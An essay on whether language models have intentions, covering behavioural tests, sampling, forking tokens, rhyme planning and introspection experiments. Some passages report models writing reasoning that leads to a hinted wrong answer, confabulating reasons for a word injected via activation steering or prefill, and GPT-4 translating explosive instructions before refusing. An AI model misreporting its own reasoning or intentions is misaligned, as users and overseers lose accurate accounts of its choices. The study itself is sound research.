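An observer usually cannot inspect an agent's model of the world or its values, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test of intention, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user had mentioned an apple instead, it kept steering the user towards "banana". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

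The two versions provably agree only if the agent would choose the best available policy under every such change, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far a language model can be understood as using a causal model of its surroundings in this near-optimal way. They also accept that the behavioural version alone covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for instance, would count as intending to warm the room because it stops heating a room that is already warm.

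Another of their tests shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have refused because it had not identified the instructions until then, or because the word led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. A naive reading would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it changed its behaviour once his knowledge was guaranteed. An experimenter has to fix one outcome without changing anything else that matters, which is hard to do by adding a sentence to the prompt.

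Random sampling also makes it harder to tell whether a model has an intention. Ward and colleagues count a reply as changed only if its meaning differs, so a switch from "large" to "big" does not affect the result. But sampling can also change a reply's meaning. When a user reported a possible heart attack, GPT-4 told him to seek emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. Suppose a model recommends aspirin in 40 percent of runs whether or not the prompt mentions an ambulance. Someone who compares one reply to each prompt has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 probability of seeing aspirin recommended only when the ambulance is mentioned, and may take this as a sign of intention. Ruling this out requires many replies to each prompt.

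The test also gives an ambiguous answer about the woman whose machine tosses a coin and phones Ann or Ben. She would not use the machine if Ann were already on the line, which suggests that she intends to reach Ann. But she would not use it if Ben were on the line either. An observer who tries both changes can work out that she intends to reach one friend or the other. The formal definition has the same ambiguity. If her alternative was to phone nobody, she intentionally causes Ann to answer when the coin lands heads, because she would not need to phone Ann if Ann were on the line anyway. If her only alternative was to phone Ben, she does not intentionally cause Ann to answer, because phoning Ben would have been just as good even without Ann already on the line. The definition therefore needs a contrast as well as a description. For example, someone may write "large" in order to mention the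 crack's size without intending to write "large" rather than "big".

### Intention as an inner state

Iwan Williams looks for intentions among the internal representations of language models. He discusses his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", then under review, in a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*. He assesses these representations by five features that philosophers have associated with intentions. He takes two of them, commitment and a role in planning, largely from Bratman. The others are directive function (an intention serves to change things, not to describe them), distality (it can concern next summer as well as the next second) and abstraction (it can leave details open).

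One of his candidates is the *function vector*, a pattern of internal activity that Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2023. A model given "rich, poor, young, old, up" can continue with "down". The researchers isolated a pattern that plays a large part in producing such opposites. When they inserted it while the model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

*Chatting with Bots* (2024), by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, contrasts function vectors with patterns that track whether a statement is true. Researchers have made a model treat false statements as true by shifting such patterns. These patterns resemble beliefs, whereas a function vector seems to represent a task for the model to perform.

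Iwan Williams finds fairly good evidence of distality, abstraction and planning in language models, though not to the degree that people show. Directive function is less straightforward, because it depends on what a representation was selected to do as well as on what it does. Hearts pump blood, and they exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. But a representation might steer a model's writing without training having selected it for doing so. The early stage of training rewards a network only for predicting text that people wrote, so a representation's power to steer the model's own writing may be a by-product.

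The same representations can also be active while the model processes a prompt, before it writes anything. At that stage they are more like the detective's list in Anscombe's supermarket example, which records what someone else is doing. Once the model starts writing, they help determine what it writes, as the shopper's list helps determine what goes in the basket.

Iwan Williams thinks commitment is the aspect of intention where language models fall furthest short. When Anthropic's model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, a representation of a possible last word, such as "rabbit", can be active before the line begins. But representations of other rhymes are active at the same time, and they also influence the line. The network produces probabilities, and the sampler draws a word from them. Williams imagines that ten runs might end with "rabbit" seven times and with a different rhyme three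 times. He concludes that the representations bias the outcome without settling it, as competing desires might.

This is a good reason to deny that the model intends to write "rabbit", but it may still be committed to something less specific. If every word with a real chance of selection rhymes, the draw cannot affect whether the couplet rhymes. The model would then resemble the woman who has settled on phoning a friend, or Ferrero with his two possible trips. But a guaranteed rhyme is not enough to establish a commitment, since a dropped stone is guaranteed to fall without being committed to falling. Something in the network would also have to keep the line directed toward a rhyme despite influences that favor other endings. Iwan Williams allows that researchers may yet find a representation that does this.

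His answer is therefore mixed. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, models have representations that are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", which he wrote with five colleagues, is more favourable to the idea that models have intentions. It distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs, and concludes that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

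*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter form of this method, in which a researcher lists what beliefs, desires and intentions each do, and classifies an internal state only if it fits exactly one list. A function vector with three of the five features would fit none of the lists. The paper argues that such internal evidence must be grounded in behaviour.

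### Stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that a system with beliefs, desires and intentions needs internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, and they look for evidence of both. They are confident that language models have the representations. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program used the model's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

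They are much less sure about the dispositions. A model that only produces text can still do a great deal, since many people now do most of their work in text. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, often write a plan and follow it through many steps, testing the results and revising what fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as intending to carry out its plan.

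Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution about attributing intentions to artificial agents. A user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually keeps no memory from one session to the next, and training may have given it only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first two reasons seem the weakest. An employee who follows an instruction still intends to do what her manager asked, and a plan need not last longer than an afternoon.

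The third reason relates to how much small changes to a prompt can change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. If rephrasing a request would have led the model to pursue something else, it is hard to say what its goal was. They suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, or that the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They leave the question open and call for more tests of whether a model's plans survive changes to the prompt.

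Sampling can make a model's behavior unstable even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model playing a bargaining game opens with a generous offer in 60 percent of runs and a mean one in the rest, then plays consistently with whichever offer it made. Someone who holds that each session has its own agent would have to say that the agent acquires its strategy only after the random draw. This isn't absurd, because a shopper who arbitrarily picks a tin of soup also acquires her intention that way. A draw may likewise influence which plan a coding agent writes, and the plan may still guide its next hundred steps. But researchers can learn very little from the consistency of the model's later play about what it intended before it made its offer.

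*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger claim about language agents, which are programs that use a language model to act and store their plans as English text. It concludes that a wide range of philosophical theories allow these programs to have beliefs and desires. They may still lack intentions, because on Bratman's theory an intention requires more than a belief and a desire.

### Draws without authorship

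Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they write. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to attribute its actions to itself.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action.
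5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" here means being about something, and it covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, whereas a woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard has meaning for her. Keshet thinks a language model's text is like the thermometer's reading. Attributing an action to oneself means taking it as one's own and being answerable for it. A woman who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she failed, and admit it or disown the promise. Keshet finds nothing comparable in a language model, and holds that sampling cannot supply it, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

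The coin cases support that remark. The coin does not make the woman any more the author of her call to Ann, but she is still the author of the plan to phone a friend, just as the manager who drew Jones's name from a hat was still responsible for dismissing him. Keshet can accept this, since he says that free will does not depend on indeterminism. So sampling plays a smaller part in his argument than his title suggests. If engineers switched to greedy decoding, he would still deny that the model owned its text, because his argument depends mainly on step 4.

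The woman chose to use a coin, whereas a language model does not choose its sampler, and engineers or users normally set the temperature. This difference supports Keshet's view that responsibility lies with the people who design, deploy and use these systems. But it does not show that a model has no intentions. The people in Libet's experiment may not have chosen to let random activity determine when they moved either, but they still intended to flex a hand.

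Now suppose that the random draws affect only a model's wording. The model is telling a landlord about a crack, and the network has determined everything except whether to write "large" or "big". Some kind of noise may have selected the typist's adjective too, and nobody thinks that this stopped her from being the author of her letter. So if the model is not the author of its message, the reason must be that it doesn't mean anything by the message or isn't answerable for it, rather than that a random draw chose the adjective.

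Sampling weakens the case for attributing an intention to a model more when it determines the content of an answer. Suppose a tenant asks whether her lease makes her pay for a survey, and the model's next token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. The model may then fluently defend whichever answer is drawn. Keshet is right that the draw was not a decision, because the model had not settled beforehand what to tell her. The same would be true of a lawyer who privately tossed a coin and then argued for the result, except that the lawyer could be held responsible for the deception.

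Keshet's evidence for step 4 is weaker than his account of randomness. He says that models learn only to continue existing text and that sampling plays no part in their training. That is true of the early stage of training, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, developers also have people or other AI systems rate a model's responses, then adjust the model to produce better ones. So training can shape what a model does as well as what it predicts. This removes one reason for denying that the model's internal states could have the function of directing its behaviour, though it does not give the model intrinsic intentionality.

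Keshet also replies to philosophers who would attribute intentions to a model because of its behaviour or internal organisation. He argues that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help people predict it without making those beliefs mean anything to the system, and that reproducing the right pattern of causes and effects is not enough for meaning either. These replies would apply to Ward and colleagues and to Iwan Williams, but they assume that an intention must have meaning for the agent in Keshet's sense. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, deny this. Keshet's conclusion is also about responsibility, but a three-year-old who hides her brother's shoes intends to hide them even if nobody would hold her fully responsible.

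### Whether the agent must know what it intends

Of these positions, only Keshet's requires a form of self-knowledge for intention, since it holds that an agent must be able to recognise its actions as its own before it can commit itself to anything. Ward and colleagues require an agent to foresee what its actions may cause, but not to know why it chose them. They apply their behavioural test to a program that plays a simple video game and cannot describe itself. The program had learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin had always been during training. It kept running towards the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so by this test it had not been trying to get the coin.

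Neither Iwan Williams's five features nor Goldstein and Levinstein's two requirements include self-knowledge. A representation could direct a model's writing, settle between options and shape later plans while the model's statements about its own intentions were all false. Williams also begins by separating intentions from beliefs, which cognitivists about intention would reject. They would want to find a belief in the model about what it is going to write, and would have to say whether the network's probability for its next word counts as such a belief. If it does, a network that gives "large" a probability of 0.6 partially believes that "large" will come next, but it has the same sort of partial belief about the next word in a stranger's letter.

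Keshet does not say how much an agent must know about its own actions. If it had to know of every selection it made, the word "large" would not count as the typist's own, and few people could count most of what they say as their own. A more reasonable requirement is that the agent can recognise the larger action as its own and answer for it. A language model could then meet the condition without knowing which of its words came from an improbable draw, as long as it could tell what it was using the words to do and whether it had produced them.

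## How much a language model has settled before it writes

When the tenant asks a language model whether her lease makes her pay for a survey of the crack in her kitchen wall, the model may have settled much of its reply before the sampler makes its first draw. It may be bound to quote clause 12 of the lease word for word. It may be bound to mention the size of the crack but free to call it "large" or "big", so that the gist is fixed but the wording is open. And whether it tells her to pay may depend on a single draw, so another run could give her the opposite advice. One reply can include all three kinds of content, and she cannot tell them apart by reading it.

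### Regenerating a reply from one point

An experimenter can tell them apart by keeping the text up to some point, having the model continue it many times with fresh random draws, and counting how the continuations turn out. Suppose the model's reply first mentions the crack and then gives a verdict. The results of 100 regenerations from each of five points might be as follows:

| Text kept | Replies that quote clause 12 | Replies that say she must pay |
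|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 |
| Up to "large" | 100 | 62 |
| Up to "big" | 100 | 57 |
| Up to "Yes" | 100 | 99 |
| Up to "No" | 100 | 2 |

The quotation appears whatever the sampler draws. The verdict depends almost entirely on whether the sampler draws "Yes" or "No". Whether it draws "large" or "big" has no clear effect on the verdict, so that choice affects only the wording.

The gap between 62 and 57 is probably due to chance. If the true share is p, the share in n replies typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.05 for a share of 0.6 and 100 replies. Halving this error takes four times as many replies. A perfect score can also be misleading, because a model that leaves out clause 12 in 3 percent of replies would still include it in all 100 replies in about one experiment in 20.

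Regenerating text from a given point shows how reliably the model reaches an outcome, but not how the model produces it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its output far ahead, but the model needs no plan to produce it.

### A single token that changes the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used regeneration to look for *forking tokens*, where sampling a likely alternative instead leads to a very different outcome. They expected most tokens to affect only the surface of a text. Some forks are unsurprising, since "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" begin different stories. But if "a" led to a holiday story and "the" to science fiction, that might suggest the model was deciding on the story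 as it wrote.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 30 prompts from each of seven tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and short stories. They produced one reply to each prompt by greedy decoding. At every position in the reply, they took up to ten of the most probable tokens, ignoring any with a probability below 5 percent, and generated 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation. They then weighted the answers by the tokens' probabilities to calculate each answer's share at each position, and used a statistical program to look for sudden shifts in those shares.

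In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first its most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At position 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. In a mathematics problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start.

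The program found at least one sudden shift in 63 percent of puzzles about joining the last letters of names and in 43 percent of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. It found one in only 7 percent of stories, for which the prompt gave two possible endings, and in none of the simple yes-or-no puzzles about coin flips.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that each reply would finish without the sampler drawing a token that sharply changed the likely outcome. This chance averaged 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task. Small risks add up over a long text, so if each token has a 1 percent chance of causing such a change, a reply has only a 0.99^160 ≈ 0.2 chance of getting through 160 tokens without one. The coin puzzles averaged 20 percent despite having no sudden shifts, because the measure also counts tokens that would have sharply changed the likely outcome but that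 the greedy reply did not choose.

With only 30 continuations, a share of 0.6 has a typical error of about 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent movement could be noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of continuations at each position in *Forking Fast* (2026), using two small models and multiple-choice questions. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, and the shares stayed level or drifted slowly except at a few points where they changed abruptly. This supports the idea that a few tokens matter much more than the rest. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model and the other two are small, so these abrupt changes may be more or less common in current leading models.

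### The same luck with a different word

Regenerating text after changing a word uses new random draws, so it does not show what the model would have written with the original draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that makes this comparison possible. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and selects the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the sampler selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. An experimenter can then change one word and reuse the original random numbers for everything after it.

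In one hypothetical example, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh random numbers, it might thank the user and ask for her favourite colour. With the original random numbers, it would say that purple is the colour of lavender. In a trial with a real model, a story's heroine was renamed from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. With fresh random numbers, the new story departed from the old one after only a few tokens.

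What the model "would have written" also depends on how the sampler works. Suppose "large", "big" and "wide" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sampler that divides the interval from 0 to 1 among them in that order picks "big" if its random number is 0.75. If a change earlier in the text makes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the same random number picks "wide", even though the probability of "big" rose the most. The sampler that Chatzi and colleagues use would have kept "big". Both samplers follow the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened. Chatzi and colleagues chose their sampler because it keeps the original token unless another token has become more probable relative to it.

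Reusing the random numbers therefore helps make Maeve's story resemble Lyra's, whether or not the network had settled on a plot. Fresh draws are a better test of what the network had settled, because anything that persists across them does not come from a particular set of draws. Fixing the random numbers so that a run repeats exactly calls for the same caution, because even a verdict that depended on a draw will then come out the same every time.

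### When a token becomes an action

In an agent, random sampling can determine what the system does as well as what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a support agent handling a customer's refund dispute. Its model assigns a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to passing the case to a person, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to refusing. The sampler draws one of these actions, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. Later steps build on that result, so two runs that began identically may end with different decisions about the refund.

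Runs also differ for reasons other than sampling. A database may change, a web page may fail to load, or the program may retrieve different documents. To find out whether the model had left a choice open, an experimenter has to replay the same tool results in each run and vary only the random draws.

Two runs can also reach the same result by different routes. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents attempted each of 27 programming tasks ten times on a cleaner version of the code and ten times on a messier one. Within a group of ten runs, the highest count of input tokens was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. For one task, the counts ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million. If all ten runs had ended in the same repair, the repair could have been settled from the start even though the route to it was open.

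### Rhymes chosen in advance

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it is writing towards something it has already chosen. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line comparing the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a line. A model that improvises chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, while a model that plans chooses "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads to it.

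The team trained a second network to break Haiku's internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which came before "rabbit" and set up the comparison.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they activated a feature for "green" after a line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot couplet, changing the features affected the last word only if they made the change at the line break.

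Making a model use an inserted word shows only that a feature for a word can direct its writing. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature gives better evidence of planning, because it shows that the model was already relying on "rabbit" to shape the line. But features for planned words were found in only about half the poems. Either the model does not always plan, or the tools, which capture only part of its activity, missed some of the plans. Since the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, the model seems to have settled on a sound before a word.

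### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". This would count as planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which the model could write without knowing the capital.

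Researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Switching off its features for the coming word made it choose "an" less reliably. The models also planned when choosing "is" in "there is 1 dog". In that case, it is less plausible that a model treats the words as a single long word, as it might with "an accountant".

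These plans cover only the next word or two. When models from the same family wrote couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. They often had a rhyme available early, but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared rhyming couplets across three families of models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's activity at the line break, and the probes did well on the largest model in each family. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of continuations, though the estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

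Those two models did change the rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the last word of the first line. They apparently refer back to that word when producing the rhyme. Information about the rhyme is present at the line break, but the models do not use it there. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning mechanisms in open models that parallel those in Haiku. It also points to models planning a whole answer. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write reasoning that leads to it, which suggests that they settled on the answer before they began to reason. That is plausible, but the hint stays in the prompt throughout, so it could instead bias each step of the reasoning without the model having settled on anything in advance.

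### Thinking of an object

In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a game of twenty questions. The user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, and the model says that it has. The user asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had thought of a cup would say "cup" each time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never committed to one object and that several remained possible throughout.

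The design of these models allows them to hold an unstated choice. The network can draw on its activity at earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so its activity at the words "I've thought of one" could in principle represent a particular object, such as a cup. That activity is computed without any random draw, so it is the same in every continuation from that point. If it represented the choice of a cup and the model went on to use that choice, almost every continuation should end with a cup. If the continuations end with many different objects, the model had probably not settled on one.

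Regenerating the last reply is a weak test of whether the model had already chosen an object, because by then the questions may have left only one that fits. An experimenter can instead vary the questions. An object chosen beforehand would stay the same whether the user began by asking if it was alive or if it was bigger than a shoe, whereas one invented at the end would depend on the questions. This test also works under greedy decoding, where the same questions always produce the same object even if the model did not choose one beforehand.

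The experimenter can also ask about each possibility separately. Suppose the model says it has thought of a whole number from 1 to 10. The experimenter asks "Is it 1?", then goes back to the same point in the conversation and asks "Is it 2?", and so on, repeating each question to measure how often the model says yes. If the model holds one number and answers honestly, the ten fractions of yes answers must add up to 1. A total of 0.3 or 2 would show that its answers did not come from a single number. But a total of 1 would not prove that the model had settled on a number, because a model that said yes to every number a tenth of the time would also have a total of 1.

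A model can settle its choice by writing "cup" in reasoning that the user does not see. The choice stays fixed as long as the program keeps that reasoning in the text that the model reads.

### A tendency or a degree of intention

If 60 of 100 regenerated replies tell the tenant to pay, one might say that the model intended to degree 0.6 to tell her to pay. Bigelow and colleagues interpret such shares as how strongly the model believes an answer. Goldstein's scale of intention also counts how often a person acts.

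Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, uses a different measure, the entropy (−Σ p log₂ p) of the model's next token just before it starts its answer. Entropy measures how uncertain that token is, and Vera treats a lower value as a sign of a more decided intention. In an experiment with 200 mathematics problems, asking a small model to reason step by step reduced the average entropy from 1.42 to 0.37 bits and raised accuracy from 5.5 to 53 percent. But entropy was a poor predictor of which individual problems the model would get right. It also does not distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer itself. The entropy is 0.97 bits whether the model gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.4, or "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.4.

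Regeneration does separate them, because it continues each reply to its verdict, but the share of replies giving an answer depends on the sampler as well as the network. If "Yes" is the more likely answer, lowering the temperature makes it even more likely, although the network hasn't changed. Someone could reply that the sampler is part of the agent, just as noise in a person's brain is part of the person. The share would then measure how often the agent gives an answer, but two people can do something equally often without being equally committed to it, like the forgetful gym-goer and the one who goes on impulse.

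A better sign of commitment is whether the model recovers from a slip. Bigelow and colleagues imagine a person who is telling a story about a hotel and accidentally says "hole". She is unlikely to change the story to fit the slip, but a language model might. It could write "hotel" in 99 of 100 regenerations and, in the one where it writes "hole", continue with a story about a hole. In that case, the 99 percent reflected only a tendency. If the model usually returned to the hotel after such a slip, something in it would be keeping the story about the hotel.

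Preparation is also evidence that a model intends an outcome and doesn't just tend toward it. Haiku's "rabbit" features led it to write words that made "rabbit" a natural ending, much as someone who intends to go to the gym packs a bag. The model advising the tenant may not prepare for either verdict before the draw. If it doesn't, it did not intend to tell her to pay, just as the woman with the coin did not intend to phone Ann.

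## Whether language models know what they have chosen

An experimenter can find out how much of a reply a model had settled by regenerating the reply many times. A tenant with a chat window is more likely to ask the model itself what it is going to advise, whether it meant to write "large", or whether its verdict was a close call. The model will probably answer fluently, but that does not show that it knows, because people in Johansson's experiment also fluently explained choices they had not made.

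Someone opening a window knows what she is doing without watching herself. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for the special way a person knows her own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels but her friends have to infer. A language model may lack this access to its choices and instead infer them from its own text, as anyone else could.

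Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection in a language model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, say that a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process links the state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused her report, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require that the model learn about its state through a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue that there is little point in asking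 a model about itself if another program can learn as much by reading the model's text.

### Predicting its own answer

Early studies asked models how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several of them. Laine and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when two rules suited a situation equally well, models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. Binder and colleagues then trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

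A model could have this advantage without privileged access, because similar models predict one another well and a model is most similar to itself. According to Lindsey, another study by Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain. Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they can draw on the concepts they have learned, but that this does not show they examine their own processing.

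Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models without fine-tuning them for the tasks. In one, a model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, anywhere from the first to the tenth. It had to answer immediately so that it could not write out the reply and read off the word. Scores ranged from 38.2 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

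These scores are hard to interpret, because a model that knew its own probabilities perfectly could still fail to predict a random draw. Suppose it will write "large" with probability 0.6 and "big" with probability 0.4. If it always predicts "large", it will be right 60 percent of the time, and no method can do better. If the sampler instead draws the prediction from the same probabilities, the prediction will match the reply only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. A score of 60 percent could therefore come from perfect knowledge of choices that were still open, or from partial knowledge of choices the model had already settled.

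A task with 196 ethical dilemmas avoids some of this difficulty by comparing probabilities. Naphade and colleagues had each model reason about a dilemma in writing ten times, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two possible actions. They also asked it, without letting it reason, which action it would eventually choose. Finally, they asked it to solve the dilemma immediately, which gave them its gut answer. They measured how far the prediction and the gut answer each were from the reasoned choice, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

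KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

Here p is the distribution of reasoned choices and q is the distribution being compared with it. Suppose a model chooses to tell a friend the truth in 60 percent of its reasoned answers. A prediction of 50 percent has a divergence of 0.03 bits, and a gut answer of 90 percent has a divergence of 0.45 bits. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the gut answers were.

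Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have hidden access to their longer-term behaviour, but their study of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a different explanation. When that model had to predict its choice, one of its later layers spread its attention over more of the text. Transferring this attention pattern to the runs that produced gut answers accounted for 23.9 percent of the difference between the gut answers and the predictions. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may predict its choice by analysing the dilemma more carefully, without using anything it has already settled.

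People do this too, as Daniel did when a friend asked whether he would be at the wedding. But giving his answer helped make it true, whereas the model's prediction has no effect on the separate runs in which it reasons about the dilemma. The prediction can therefore be accurate without committing the model to anything.

Naphade and colleagues also gave the models two tasks that required reasoning backwards from text. In one, a model had to identify which of five wordings of a question had produced its reply. In the other, a guessing game, it had to recover a secret word from clues written by a copy of itself. Every model scored above 90 percent in the guessing game, so those scores are of little use for comparing them. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance about twice in 100 experiments. But the comparison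 was with an average over other models, so a closely related model might have done as well as the model itself.

### Whether it meant to say a word

To test whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell what they had meant to say, Lindsey *prefilled* some of their replies, which means he placed text in them as if the model had written it. He showed a model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

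Lindsey then repeated the test while altering the model's internal activity. He found a pattern that represented bread by recording the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for 100 other words. He added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before "bread" appeared as its reply. The model was then more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

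The written conversation was the same with and without the added pattern, so the model cannot have based its answer on the text alone. Lindsey tried 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and compared the matching pattern with patterns for unrelated words. He also checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten it. Adding the pattern later, while the model processed the question of whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in disavowals among the nine Claude models in regular use that he tested.

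This is better evidence of privileged access than a correct prediction, because an outsider who read the conversation would have no reason to change her verdict. But it does not show that the model remembers an intention. Lindsey suggests that part of the network checks how likely the reply was, given the network's earlier activity. The bread pattern would make "bread" more likely, so the reply would pass the check. A person who had been thinking about bread might also accept that she had meant to say "bread", even if she had never settled on the word.

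*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a model answered a question and then reported whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The researchers could shift this report in either direction by replacing the stored results of the model's processing of the question, which the network uses when it writes later tokens. In one case, the question left the topic open and the model chose its own. When the researchers swapped in the stored results from a question about haggis, the model reported a prefill that had never happened. In another case, they prefilled text on a specific topic, which the model normally detected. When they swapped in the stored results from a question that matched the text, the model became less likely to report the prefill.

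The researchers say these stored results represent the model's intent, but the results come from the tokens of the user's question, so they may also represent what the user asked for. A model that seems to have received a request about haggis, and finds an answer about something else, has reason to suspect interference even if it has no record of what it intended. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment, because a request for any word that comes to mind does not call for "bread".

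The wording of the question might also affect what a model reports, so *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) varies it. One version mentions a possible "prefill attack", while another asks only whether the model wrote every word of its earlier turns.

However these tests are worded, a model cannot always distinguish a sampled word from one an experimenter prefilled. Suppose the sampler might draw either "large" or "big", and an experimenter prefills "big". Unless the program marks prefilled text, the network receives the same input as if the sampler had drawn "big", so the model can only estimate how likely it was to have written the word.

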